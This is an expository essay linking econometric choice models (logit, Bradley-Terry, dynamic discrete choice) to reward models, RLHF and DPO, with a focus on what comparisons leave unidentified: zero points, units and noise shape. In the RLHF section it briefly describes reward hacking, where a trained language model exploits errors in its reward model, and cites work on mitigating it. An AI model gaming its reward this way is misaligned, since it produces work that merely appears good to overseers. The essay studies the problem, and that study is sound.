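# Identifying Human Values from Choices: Normalizations, Exclusion Restrictions and Instruments in Econometrics and in Learned Reward Models

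## How economists and AI developers infer preferences from choices

Economists and AI developers both try to infer what people want from what they choose. An economist might have a survey of how several thousand commuters travel to work, while a chatbot developer might have a file of comparisons in which paid annotators picked the better of two answers. Both look for a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every option so that people tend to choose the options with higher numbers. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a reward function, and Koyejo treats the two terms as equivalent in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists other examples of the same task: workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons, physicians weighing the risks of a treatment, and expert drivers whose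 skill engineers want a machine to reproduce.

Many utility functions fit the same choices equally well, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them. Economists have dealt with this problem for decades by adding assumptions. Developers who train AI systems on human judgements use largely the same formulas, so they need similar assumptions.

### The random utility model

Suppose a commuter can take the train, the bus or the car. In a random utility model the commuter attaches a utility to each option i,

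U(i) = V(i) + e(i),

and takes the option with the highest total. V(i) is the systematic part, which depends on things the analyst can record, such as the fare and the travel time. The term e(i) collects whatever else matters to the commuter and stays hidden from the analyst: a bad knee, a dislike of crowds, a passing mood. Because of the hidden terms the analyst can predict only the probability of a choice. The commuter prefers i to j whenever e(j) − e(i) is smaller than V(i) − V(j), and the probability of choosing i is the probability that this holds against every rival j at once.

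The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927 to explain how people compare stimuli. McFadden (1972) brought the approach into applied economics with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper that appeared in print in 1974.

To get numbers out of the model, the analyst has to pick a distribution for the hidden terms. The usual pick is the Gumbel or extreme-value distribution, under which the probability that e(i) falls below t is exp(−exp(−t)). If the hidden terms are independent draws from it, the choice probabilities take a simple form:

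P(i) = exp(V(i)) / [exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2)) + … + exp(V(J))],

where J is the number of options. Econometricians call this the multinomial logit formula and machine-learning researchers call it softmax. Give the train a systematic utility of 2, the bus 1 and the car 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the commuter takes the train with probability 67 percent, the bus with 24 percent and the car with 9 percent.

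Conversely, McFadden (1976) reports in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that the Gumbel distribution is the only one that yields the logit formula when the hidden terms are independent and identically distributed. He calls it "Weibull", a name that statisticians now give to a different distribution. So an analyst who interprets a softmax as the behaviour of a utility maximizer with independent, identically distributed hidden terms is assuming that those terms are Gumbel.

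McFadden also points out that the hidden terms can be interpreted in two ways. One person may draw fresh tastes at every choice, or the analyst may be sampling at random from a population of people with different but fixed tastes. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so if 73 of 100 annotators pick answer A over answer B, the formula fits equally well whether all of them lean mildly towards A or 73 of them would always pick it.

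McFadden tested his method early on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway then under construction around San Francisco. He recalls in Access Magazine that the official 1973 forecast predicted BART would carry about 15 percent of all work trips. His group surveyed travellers before the opening, estimated their utilities and forecast 6.3 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. But he adds that the group was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport, which would tend to raise the BART forecast, and bus ridership, which would tend to lower it. An accurate forecast of one total is therefore fairly weak evidence that the estimated utilities are correct.

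### From two options to a reward model

With only two options the logit formula reduces to

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(1) − V(2)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference between their utilities. If that gap is 0, the probability of choosing the first option is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent for a gap of 1, 88 percent for a gap of 2 and 95 percent for a gap of 3. Conversely, if people choose the first option 73 percent of the time, the analyst can infer a gap of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, but not the level of either utility.

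Developers of chatbots use this formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training a model to score well on a reward learned from people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline and credits it to the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues on OpenAI's InstructGPT. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on good answers written by people, which teaches it to follow instructions in a reasonable style. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Writing is slow and expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is seldom one correct answer to write.

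The developers next collect comparisons. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on several models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advises the user to check a current source. The user prefers the second answer, and the dataset records that preference.

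From many such records the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They commonly build it from a pretrained language model by removing the final layer, which predicts words, and putting in its place a layer that outputs one number. For each pair, training lowers the quantity

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Suppose the network currently gives the Zuma answer 0.7 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.2. The gap is −0.5, the formula assigns the person's actual pick a probability of only 38 percent, and the loss is 0.97. If training moves the gap to +1, the probability rises to 73 percent and the loss falls to 0.31. When the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, all of this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between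 the two answers' features. An econometrician of the 1970s would have recognized it at once.

Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They subtract a penalty from the score, equal to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by a weight τ. The penalty grows as the language model's answer probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model it started from. The reward model is only an estimate, and a language model trained without such a penalty tends to produce answers that exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

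### Skipping the separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same objective by a shorter route. Write q(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some prompt, and p(y) for the probability after training. For a given reward r, the p that maximizes average reward minus the penalty has an exact formula:

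p(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Training tilts the starting model towards answers with high reward, and a small τ makes the tilt steep. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards differ by 1 and τ is 0.5, then the odds between them become exp(2) to 1, which is 88 percent against 12 percent.

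Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = τ log(p(y)/q(y)) + τ log Z. A comparison involves two answers to the same prompt, so the unknown term τ log Z is the same for both and cancels in the difference. The reward gap can then be written in terms of the language model's own probabilities. In the example, 0.5 × log(0.88/0.5) − 0.5 × log(0.12/0.5) equals the gap of 1, up to rounding. Developers can therefore put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model directly until the recorded picks become probable, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage.

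DPO saves a good deal of computation but still relies on the same assumptions about people. Liu and colleagues note that it assumes a single number can represent each answer's appeal and that the Bradley-Terry formula links those numbers to choices. Some later methods relax the second assumption. Others replace the human annotator with a language model that applies written principles. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the preferences encoded this way no longer trace back to a sample of people.

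### Choices that look ahead

A commuter's choice today leaves tomorrow's options much as they were. Other choices change what a person will face later, and for these both fields use a Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out its parts. At each date the person is in a state s and takes an action a, which brings an immediate reward r(s, a). Transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each possible next state s′. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The value function V(s) is the largest discounted total that the person can expect from state s onwards, and it satisfies Bellman's equation:

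V(s) = the maximum over actions a of Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states, so Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

A mechanic decides every month whether to keep or replace a bus engine. In a worked example, Rawat uses rewards of 1 for keeping a low-mileage engine, 0.2 for keeping a high-mileage engine, and −0.5 for replacing either one. Suppose that a low-mileage engine has an even chance of becoming a high-mileage one by next month, that a high-mileage engine stays that way until it is replaced, that a replacement starts the next month at low mileage, and that β is 0.9. Solving Bellman's equation gives a value of 5.34 for the low-mileage state and 4.31 for the high-mileage state. At high mileage, keeping the engine is then worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08, and replacing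 it is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31. The mechanic therefore replaces the engine even though keeping it brings a higher reward this month. An observer who ignored the future would have to infer that replacing the engine brings the higher immediate reward.

People in the same recorded state do not always act alike, so the analyst again adds a hidden Gumbel term to the value of each action. The choice probabilities are again a softmax, with Q(s, a) in place of the systematic utility, and a smoothed maximum replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation. John Rust extended McFadden's model in this way in 1987. In the resulting field, called dynamic discrete choice, economists infer rewards from observed states and actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 with the same aim of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue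 it.

The two literatures developed separately and use different terms. For example, "policy" means a tax or a regulation to an economist, and a rule for choosing actions to a machine-learning researcher. Kang proves that the most common versions of their models share the same equations once the scale and mean of the hidden terms are set to match. The models differ only in how they explain the randomness in choices. Economists attribute it to influences that the person knows and the analyst does not. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the agent randomizes on purpose, because its objective includes a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. Both explanations imply the same probability for every action in every state, so data on states and actions cannot show which is right. Rawat traces a single line of development from McFadden's logit through Rust's dynamic model and maximum-entropy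 inverse reinforcement learning to DPO.

### What each field wants the utility for

Economists and AI developers want utility functions because they expect to use them in situations where past behaviour alone is no guide. If they only wanted to reproduce past behaviour, an economist could summarize how people acted and an engineer could train a system to copy the demonstrations, and neither would need a utility function.

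Economists mainly want to predict what a change in policy would do and whether it would make people better off. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little for anyone to learn its effects from history. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher fuel tax made most citizens better off, raised total tax revenue from cars, and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The claim that most citizens would be better off depends on the estimated utilities in a way that a forecast of car sales might not.

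AI developers infer a reward function from people and train a system to optimize it. They do this because nobody knows how to write down a reward function for a task like cleaning a table. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) estimated a route-preference function for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters, from 110 million trips. They report that it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

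These purposes require different things of the estimate. The Danish study extrapolates to taxes that nobody in it had lived under, but it evaluates only a few rates, which the researchers chose. A training algorithm searches for the highest-scoring answers, including ones unlike any that annotators compared, so errors in the reward far from the data can affect what the system learns to do. If a developer only wants answers that annotators will prefer in similar comparisons, a reward that predicts those comparisons is enough. A developer who wants the reward to represent what people value needs roughly what an economist needs for a welfare claim. Rawat argues that training on preferences does not supply this unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation, one that ties the scores to the preferences behind the choices.

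### The vocabulary of identification

Econometricians use three terms to describe how far choices determine preferences. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. The combined weight of a bowl and the flour in it does not identify the weight of the flour unless the weight of the empty bowl is also known. Two utility functions are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same choices in the data. For example, a colleague who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or fear the lift, and either motive would produce the same choices. Under *partial identification*, the data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a set of possible values rather than a single one. If a shopper buys a coat at 80 euros but would have refused it at 100, we know only that the shopper values it somewhere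 between those prices.

A *normalization* narrows the possibilities further by fixing a value, such as a zero or a unit, that the data cannot determine, as mapmakers do when they measure height from sea level. It is harmless only if no conclusion depends on it. Moving the zero does not change a 200-metre difference in height between two hills, but it can change whether one is twice as high as the other.

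An *exclusion restriction* is the assumption that a variable affects one part of the model and has no direct effect on another. For example, an economist might assume that the length of the queue at a café affects whether a customer buys a coffee but not how much she enjoys drinking it. This could be wrong, because a long wait might make the coffee less enjoyable, and the economist probably couldn't tell from sales records alone.

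An *instrument* is a variable that shifts a cause of interest, is unrelated to the unobserved influences on the outcome, and affects the outcome only through that cause. If a gym gives away memberships by lottery, winning changes how much people exercise, is unrelated to how healthy they already were, and presumably affects their health only through exercise. This last assumption is an exclusion restriction, and every instrument requires one.

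More data of the same kind can make an estimate more precise, but it cannot fix a failure of identification. Suppose 73 of 100 independent comparisons favour answer A over answer B. The estimated reward gap is about 0.99, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.55 to 1.44. With 10,000 comparisons split in the same proportion, the interval shrinks to between 0.95 and 1.04. But no number of comparisons between A and B can establish whether the two rewards are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100, because the gap is the same in both cases.

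The South African example can fail in the same way. The preferred answer was more accurate, but also longer and more cautious. If every pair in a dataset followed that pattern, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length would predict the same choices and score equally well on held-out pairs of the same kind. A few hundred pairs in which the accurate answer was shorter would do more to distinguish the two rewards than a million more pairs like the original. In the engine example, the analyst observes how often the mechanic replaces the engine in each of two states and tries to recover four rewards from those two probabilities. A century of maintenance records would make the estimated probabilities more precise, but the analyst would still have only two probabilities from which to recover four rewards.

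## The zero point and the unit of a learned reward

Comparisons determine the gap between two rewards but not their level. A reward model covers many prompts, and each prompt has an unknown level of its own. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x, and let b(x) be any function of the prompt alone. Now define a second reward, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x). For two answers to the same prompt,

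r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = [r(x, y1) + b(x)] − [r(x, y2) + b(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so r and r′ predict the same probability for every pair an annotator could see. The function b(x) could be 5 for questions about soup and −300 for questions about tax law without changing the fit to the data.

The problem is milder when people compare items from a single pool. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all the items to add up to zero. One constraint is enough because chains of comparisons link the items. If people choose A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time, the gap between the scores of A and C is about 2, even if nobody has compared them. Annotators of chatbot answers normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so no chain links an answer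 about soup to an answer about tax law, and each prompt has its own free constant.

Liu and colleagues point out that when a reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify only the weights that affect reward differences. Prompt length, for example, is the same for both answers, so its weight drops out. But prompts still matter when they change which answer is better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in creative writing. Comparisons can reveal that difference because it changes the reward gap between a short answer and a long one.

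### Where the constant goes in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same choices and lead to the same language model after training with the KL penalty. The second result follows from the formula for the trained model, p(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z. Adding b to every reward for a prompt multiplies each numerator by exp(b/τ). Z is the sum of the numerators, so it is multiplied by the same factor and the probabilities stay the same.

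DPO scores an answer by τ log(p(y)/q(y)), which leaves out τ log Z. In the earlier example, the starting model gives two answers equal probability, the reward gap is 1, and τ is 0.5. If the rewards are 1 and 0, τ log Z is 0.72 and the DPO scores are 0.28 and −0.72. If the rewards are 101 and 100, τ log Z is 100.72 and the scores are the same. Adding a constant to every reward raises τ log Z by that constant and leaves the scores unchanged.

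So DPO sets a zero automatically. For every prompt, the average of exp(score/τ) over the starting model's answers equals 1, and an answer scores zero if training leaves its probability unchanged. The zero therefore depends on the starting model. A mediocre answer can score well above zero on a prompt that the starting model handles badly, and a good answer can score below zero on a prompt where the starting model usually does even better.

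The cancellation also requires two answers to the same prompt. Some datasets instead contain single answers, each with a rating such as a thumbs-up. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that the constant does not cancel in such data, so the developer has to estimate it.

### How developers set the zero

Developers who train a separate reward model have to choose its zero point themselves. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a single constant to the reward model's output so that the answers written by their labellers had an average score of 0 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). This fixed the overall level of the scores but did not change the learned differences in level between prompts.

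Other methods set a zero for each prompt. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) collects baseline answers before training and measures rewards relative to them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys current methods, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the developer samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a simpler form of centring, which subtracts a running mean of recent rewards.

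None of these shifts changes the best attainable language model. Developers make them to help with training. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses a limited sample of answers to estimate which probabilities to raise, and a large constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt makes those estimates noisier.

### When the constant matters

b(x) has no effect when a system only picks the best of several answers to one prompt, but it can change the result when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose a reward model gives two answers about soup scores of 3 and 2, and two answers about tax law scores of 1 and 0. A developer who wants to keep the best two of the four for a training set would keep both soup answers. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt could not rule out adding 2.5 to both tax scores, and with that change the developer would keep one answer of each kind.

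Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this matters on HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They took 378 prompts with four answers each, scored all the answers with six reward models, and kept the top 30 percent by each model's score. The answers kept had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for the whole pool. They then centred the scores by subtracting the average score of twelve reference answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt intact, but the average rating of the answers kept fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. In the worst case, centring replaced half of the selection, swapping answers with an average rating of 3.31 for answers averaging 2.65.

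Three of the six models had learned from pairwise comparisons, which do not directly constrain b(x), so it is a little surprising that the level of their scores carried useful information about quality. A plausible explanation is that a network scores every prompt with the same parameters. If it learns from one prompt that evasive answers are bad, it may give low scores to all four answers to another prompt when all four are evasive, though the comparisons do not guarantee this.

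Ratings can fix the zero point that comparisons leave undetermined, because a model that has to predict the rating itself cannot shift its scores freely. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by training otherwise matched models on ratings from 5,239 prompts. One version learned to match each prompt's average rating, and another learned only the differences within prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the second version was slightly better at identifying which of two answers had the higher rating, with 76.1 percent accuracy against 75.3 percent. But when the models were used to select answers across prompts, the second version's selection had an average rating 0.118 points lower. A benchmark that checks only rankings within prompts would have scored the second version higher, even though it was worse at selecting across prompts.

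Fixed thresholds have the same problem. For five of the six reward models, a cut-off that kept 30 percent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half, but 46 to 60 percent in the related dataset HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better answers, since those in HelpSteer2 come from different sources. Still, a developer who blocks every answer scoring below, say, −1 is relying on a zero point that the comparisons do not determine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends converting scores into calibrated probabilities before using them as a safety filter.

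### Bending and adding rewards

Developers sometimes pass a reward through a nonlinear function before training on it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* so that rewards would level off once an answer was good enough. Suppose one answer beats a decent reference answer 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent of the time. Most people would see little difference between them, but training on the raw Bradley-Terry reward, with the penalty weight τ set to 1, multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10. Wang and colleagues instead used log σ(z), which is nearly linear for very negative z and nearly flat for large z.

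Applying this function directly to a learned reward would make the result depend on b(x). If two answers have rewards 1 and 0, the gap between them after the transformation is 0.38. Adding 3 to both rewards first shrinks the gap to 0.03, while subtracting 3 widens it to 0.92. All three versions fit the comparisons equally well, but they would push the language model towards the better answer with very different force.

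Wang and colleagues solve this by subtracting the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)).

The unknown constant appears in both the answer's reward and the reference's reward, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The transformed reward is the log of the probability that an annotator prefers the answer to the reference. For harmlessness, the references were canned refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference reward for each prompt was the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards, estimated from 64 sampled answers.

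The transformed rewards are also easier to combine. If annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently, the sum of the two transformed rewards is the log-probability that an answer beats the reference on both. Suppose answer A beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each quality, while answer B does so with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. The raw log-odds add up to 4.39 for both answers, so a plain sum treats them as equally good. The transformed sum favours A, which beats the reference on both qualities with probability 0.81, against 0.45 for B. In the paper's experiments, a small language model trained on the transformed sum did better than one trained on the raw sum at every strength of the KL penalty, according to a separate evaluator model.

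But the choice of reference can now change which answer is preferred. Suppose the developer picks a stricter harmlessness reference whose reward is 3 units higher. Answer A's probability of beating it drops from 0.9 to 0.31, and answer B's drops from 0.99 to 0.83. The probabilities of passing both tests become 0.28 for A and 0.37 for B, so the preferred answer changes from A to B. In the later results in *Poolwise*, the loss from centring also depended on which language model had written the reference answers. The comparisons do not establish that the reference marks the point where an answer becomes good enough, so a developer who uses this transformation needs a separate argument for that.

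A plain sum of raw rewards avoids the problem, because the two unknown functions of the prompt add up to a third, which also doesn't affect choices within a prompt. However, the sum depends on the units of each reward. Doubling the helpfulness reward while leaving the harmlessness reward unchanged doubles the weight on helpfulness.

### The unit is the spread of the noise

To see where the unit comes from, give the hidden term in the random utility model an explicit size. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the utility of an answer as

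U(i) = r(x, y_i) + λ(x) e(i),

where e(i) is a standard Gumbel term and λ(x) (in our notation) is a noise scale that may vary with the prompt. The probability of choosing answer 1 is then

P(1 over 2) = σ([r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)] / λ(x)).

If both the rewards and the noise scale λ double, the probability stays the same, so comparisons identify only the reward gap divided by the noise scale. The usual convention fixes the unit by setting λ to 1 for every prompt. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes this as assuming "standard" Gumbel noise.

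The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward, which makes the zero point arbitrary but does not remove the unit. Raheja and Pochhi call the reward "scale-free" because of this dependence on differences, which is too loose. With λ fixed at 1, doubling a reward gap from 1 to 2 raises the choice probability from 73 to 88 percent, a difference that is easy to test with choice data.

Setting λ to 1 is harmless if the true noise scale is the same for every prompt, because all the estimated rewards are then off by the same factor. The trained model depends on r/τ, so the developer can correct the error by changing τ by that factor, and developers already tune τ by trial and error.

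It is much less clear that the noise should be equally large everywhere. Annotators may find it hard to judge a long answer about drug interactions and easy to spot a typo. In a simulation in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), when the noise scale doubles, a pair that the simulated annotator labelled correctly 90 percent of the time is labelled correctly only 75 percent of the time, just as if the reward gap had halved.

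The first of two example prompts is a question about medication, where the better answer is worth 2 units more but the noise scale is 4. On the second prompt, the better answer only avoids a clumsy phrase and is worth 0.5 units more, and the noise scale is 0.5. The last two rows of the table show the result when the developer trains a language model that starts out giving both answers equal probability, with τ equal to 1.

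| | Medication question | Clumsy phrase |
|---|---|---|
| True reward gap | 2 | 0.5 |
| Noise scale | 4 | 0.5 |
| Gap that the reward model records | 0.5 | 1 |
| Annotators who pick the better answer | 62% | 73% |
| Probability of the better answer after training on the true gap | 88% | 62% |
| Probability of the better answer after training on the recorded gap | 62% | 73% |

The reward model ranks the responses correctly on each prompt, but it scores the smaller improvement as twice as large as the bigger one. More annotators would not fix this, because 62 and 73 percent are the correct choice probabilities. Training then puts too little weight on the medication question and too much on the phrasing.

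### One unit for all prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a theorem that explains exactly what goes wrong. They consider preferences over whole language models and not just over single answers. Write π(y | x) for the probability that model π gives answer y to prompt x. The value of the model is

the sum over all prompts x and answers y of π(y | x) r(x, y),

where r already includes how much each prompt matters. The theorem says that two rewards r1 and r2 represent the same preference over models exactly when

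r1(x, y) = a r2(x, y) + b(x)

for some function b and a single positive number a, the same for every prompt.

If the equation holds, a model's value under r1 is a times its value under r2, plus the sum of all the b(x), because the answer probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. That sum is the same for every model, so the ranking does not change. Conversely, if the two rewards rank all models alike, one value must be a rising straight-line function of the other, with slope a, because both values change linearly when one mixes the probabilities of two models. Changing a model's answer to one prompt then shows that every reward gap under r1 is a times the gap under r2, with the same a for every prompt.

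So the theorem allows a separate zero for each prompt but not a separate unit. Noise that varies by prompt breaks this condition, because the recorded reward is r(x, y)/λ(x) + b(x), with 1/λ(x) in place of the common a. In the example, 1/λ(x) is 0.25 for the medication question and 2 for the clumsy phrase. Suppose model M gives the better answer about medication, model N has the better phrasing, and they are otherwise identical. Under the true reward, M is ahead by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Under the recorded reward, N is ahead by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A developer who chose between them by average recorded reward would pick the wrong one, even though the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

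Language models share parameters between prompts, so improving one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO training run and found that the loss on 27 percent of them was higher than at the start, although the overall loss had fallen. The training algorithm was making trade-offs between prompts, and those trade-offs depend on the reward's units. If a model could learn the ideal response to each prompt independently, getting the units wrong would only mean pushing too hard on some prompts and too little on others. The trade-offs are part of Whitfill and Slocum's argument for asking annotators how much they would pay for an improvement, and of their proof that no algorithm can always find the best model from annotators' choices alone.

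Some training methods change the units again. In its original form, GRPO divides the centred rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt. With two answers per prompt, reward gaps of 2 and 0.5 both become 2. This step would discard the right units even if the reward model had recovered them.

The theorem assumes that the value of a better answer to one prompt does not depend on how the model answers other prompts. A developer's preference that a chatbot treat two rival politicians alike would violate this assumption, because the best answer about one politician depends on what the chatbot says about the other. No reward that scores one answer at a time could represent that preference, whatever its unit.

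### Can the noise scale be estimated?

Extra information about rewards can sometimes separate the gap from the noise. Khorasani and colleagues study a model in which each comparison has a known margin m, measured in reward units, and a score equal to (reward gap − m)/λ. Take three answers A, B and C to one prompt. Add the score for A against B to the score for B against C, and subtract the score for A against C. The reward gaps cancel, which leaves

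−(m_AB + m_BC − m_AC)/λ.

If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, this is zero for every λ and gives no information about the noise. If all three margins are 1, it equals −1/λ, so a value of −0.25 would mean λ is 4. In general, the scores identify the noise scale if and only if no set of fixed numbers, one for each answer, has differences that match all the margins.

This result is difficult to use in practice. Annotators' labels do not reveal the scores directly, and most prompts in the training data have only one pair of answers, which can never identify λ. The researchers therefore estimate the scale with a small network that pools information across prompts. They restrict its output to between 0.5 and 2 and set its geometric mean to 1, which is another normalization. That range is too narrow to allow the eightfold difference in noise between the two prompts in the table. They caution that the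 estimated scale may reflect their models' errors as well as annotators' uncertainty. The best version of their method won 68 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO on 400 prompts, but it also used preference-strength margins and corrected for the length of answers, so we cannot tell how much the noise scale contributed.

Economists face the same ambiguity when they compare groups of respondents. Suppose commuters in one city have logit coefficients of −0.8 per euro of fare and −1.6 per ten minutes of travel, and commuters in another city have −0.4 and −0.8. The second group may care half as much about both, or it may care just as much and choose with twice the noise. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed setting the first group's noise scale to 1, assuming that both groups have the same underlying tastes, and estimating the second group's scale relative to the first, which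 would be 2 in this example.

The assumption of common tastes is partly testable, because it implies that all the coefficients differ between the cities by the same factor. If the second city's coefficient for travel time were −1.5 instead of −0.8, no single factor would fit and the analyst could reject the assumption. But passing the test does not prove that tastes are the same, since a group that cared exactly half as much about everything would also pass. Economists often avoid the issue by reporting ratios of coefficients, because the noise scale cancels. In this example, commuters in both cities would pay 2 euros to save ten minutes.

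A developer could try the same test with types of prompts instead of cities, for example by estimating how much accuracy, length and politeness matter for medical questions and for limericks. But common tastes are much less plausible here. Accuracy *should* matter more in medical advice than in a limerick, so the developer may want to keep a difference in coefficients. Ratios don't help much either, because ordinary preference datasets contain no feature that, like the fare, is worth the same to the annotator on every prompt.

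## What the assumed noise distribution contributes

The noise scale λ changes the size of the noise but not its shape. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that the difference between the two hidden terms follows a logistic distribution, which independent Gumbel terms produce. Suppose 90 percent of annotators choose answer A over answer B. Under logistic noise, the reward gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Economists often assume instead that the difference is normal, which gives the probit model. The gap is then 1.28, the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90 percent of the time.

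Those two numbers are in different units, so they don't necessarily conflict. But the ratios between gaps also depend on the assumed distribution. The table sets the gap implied by a 90 percent majority to 1 under each assumption. The Cauchy distribution in the last column is also bell-shaped, but it produces extreme values far more often than the normal distribution.

| Share choosing the better answer | Gap under logistic noise | Gap under normal noise | Gap under Cauchy noise |
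|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2.09 | 1.82 | 10.3 |
| 99.9% | 3.14 | 2.41 | 103 |

Suppose language model M improves one answer, and 99 percent of annotators prefer the new version, while model N improves two answers, and 90 percent prefer the new version of each. Given these same choices, M has the larger total gain in reward if the noise is assumed to be logistic (4.60 against 4.39), but N has the larger gain if it is assumed to be normal (2.56 against 2.33). Tuning the penalty weight τ cannot correct a wrong assumption about the noise, because it multiplies every reward gap by the same factor.

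Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that reward training recovers annotators' underlying preference distribution if the annotators choose by the Bradley-Terry rule. They describe whether annotators follow this rule as "essentially an empirical question".

### Learning the shape from three answers

Data on three answers to the same prompt can help with that question. Suppose 90 percent choose A over B and 90 percent choose B over C. The gap between A and C is then twice the gap between A and B. The share choosing A over C should be 98.8 percent under logistic noise, 99.5 percent under normal noise, and 94.9 percent under Cauchy noise. The Cauchy distribution would be fairly easy to rule out. Telling logistic from normal noise would take about a thousand comparisons of A with C, even if the developer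 already knew the other two percentages exactly.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a general version of this. Suppose two rewards fit all the comparisons, each with its own noise distribution. Answers that win more often must have larger gaps under both rewards, so the gap under one reward is some increasing function m of the gap under the other. Gaps also add up along a chain. If A beats B by u and B beats C by v, then A beats C by u + v, and so

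m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

If this holds for a rich enough set of gaps, m must be a straight line through zero. The two rewards then differ only in their unit, which is the same for all prompts, and their zero, which can vary by prompt. The developer doesn't need to know the noise distribution in advance. If each prompt has only two possible answers, there are no chains, and m can be curved.

The proof requires the noise to have the same distribution for every prompt and every pair of answers. If the noise is larger for medical questions than for typos, the proof fails.

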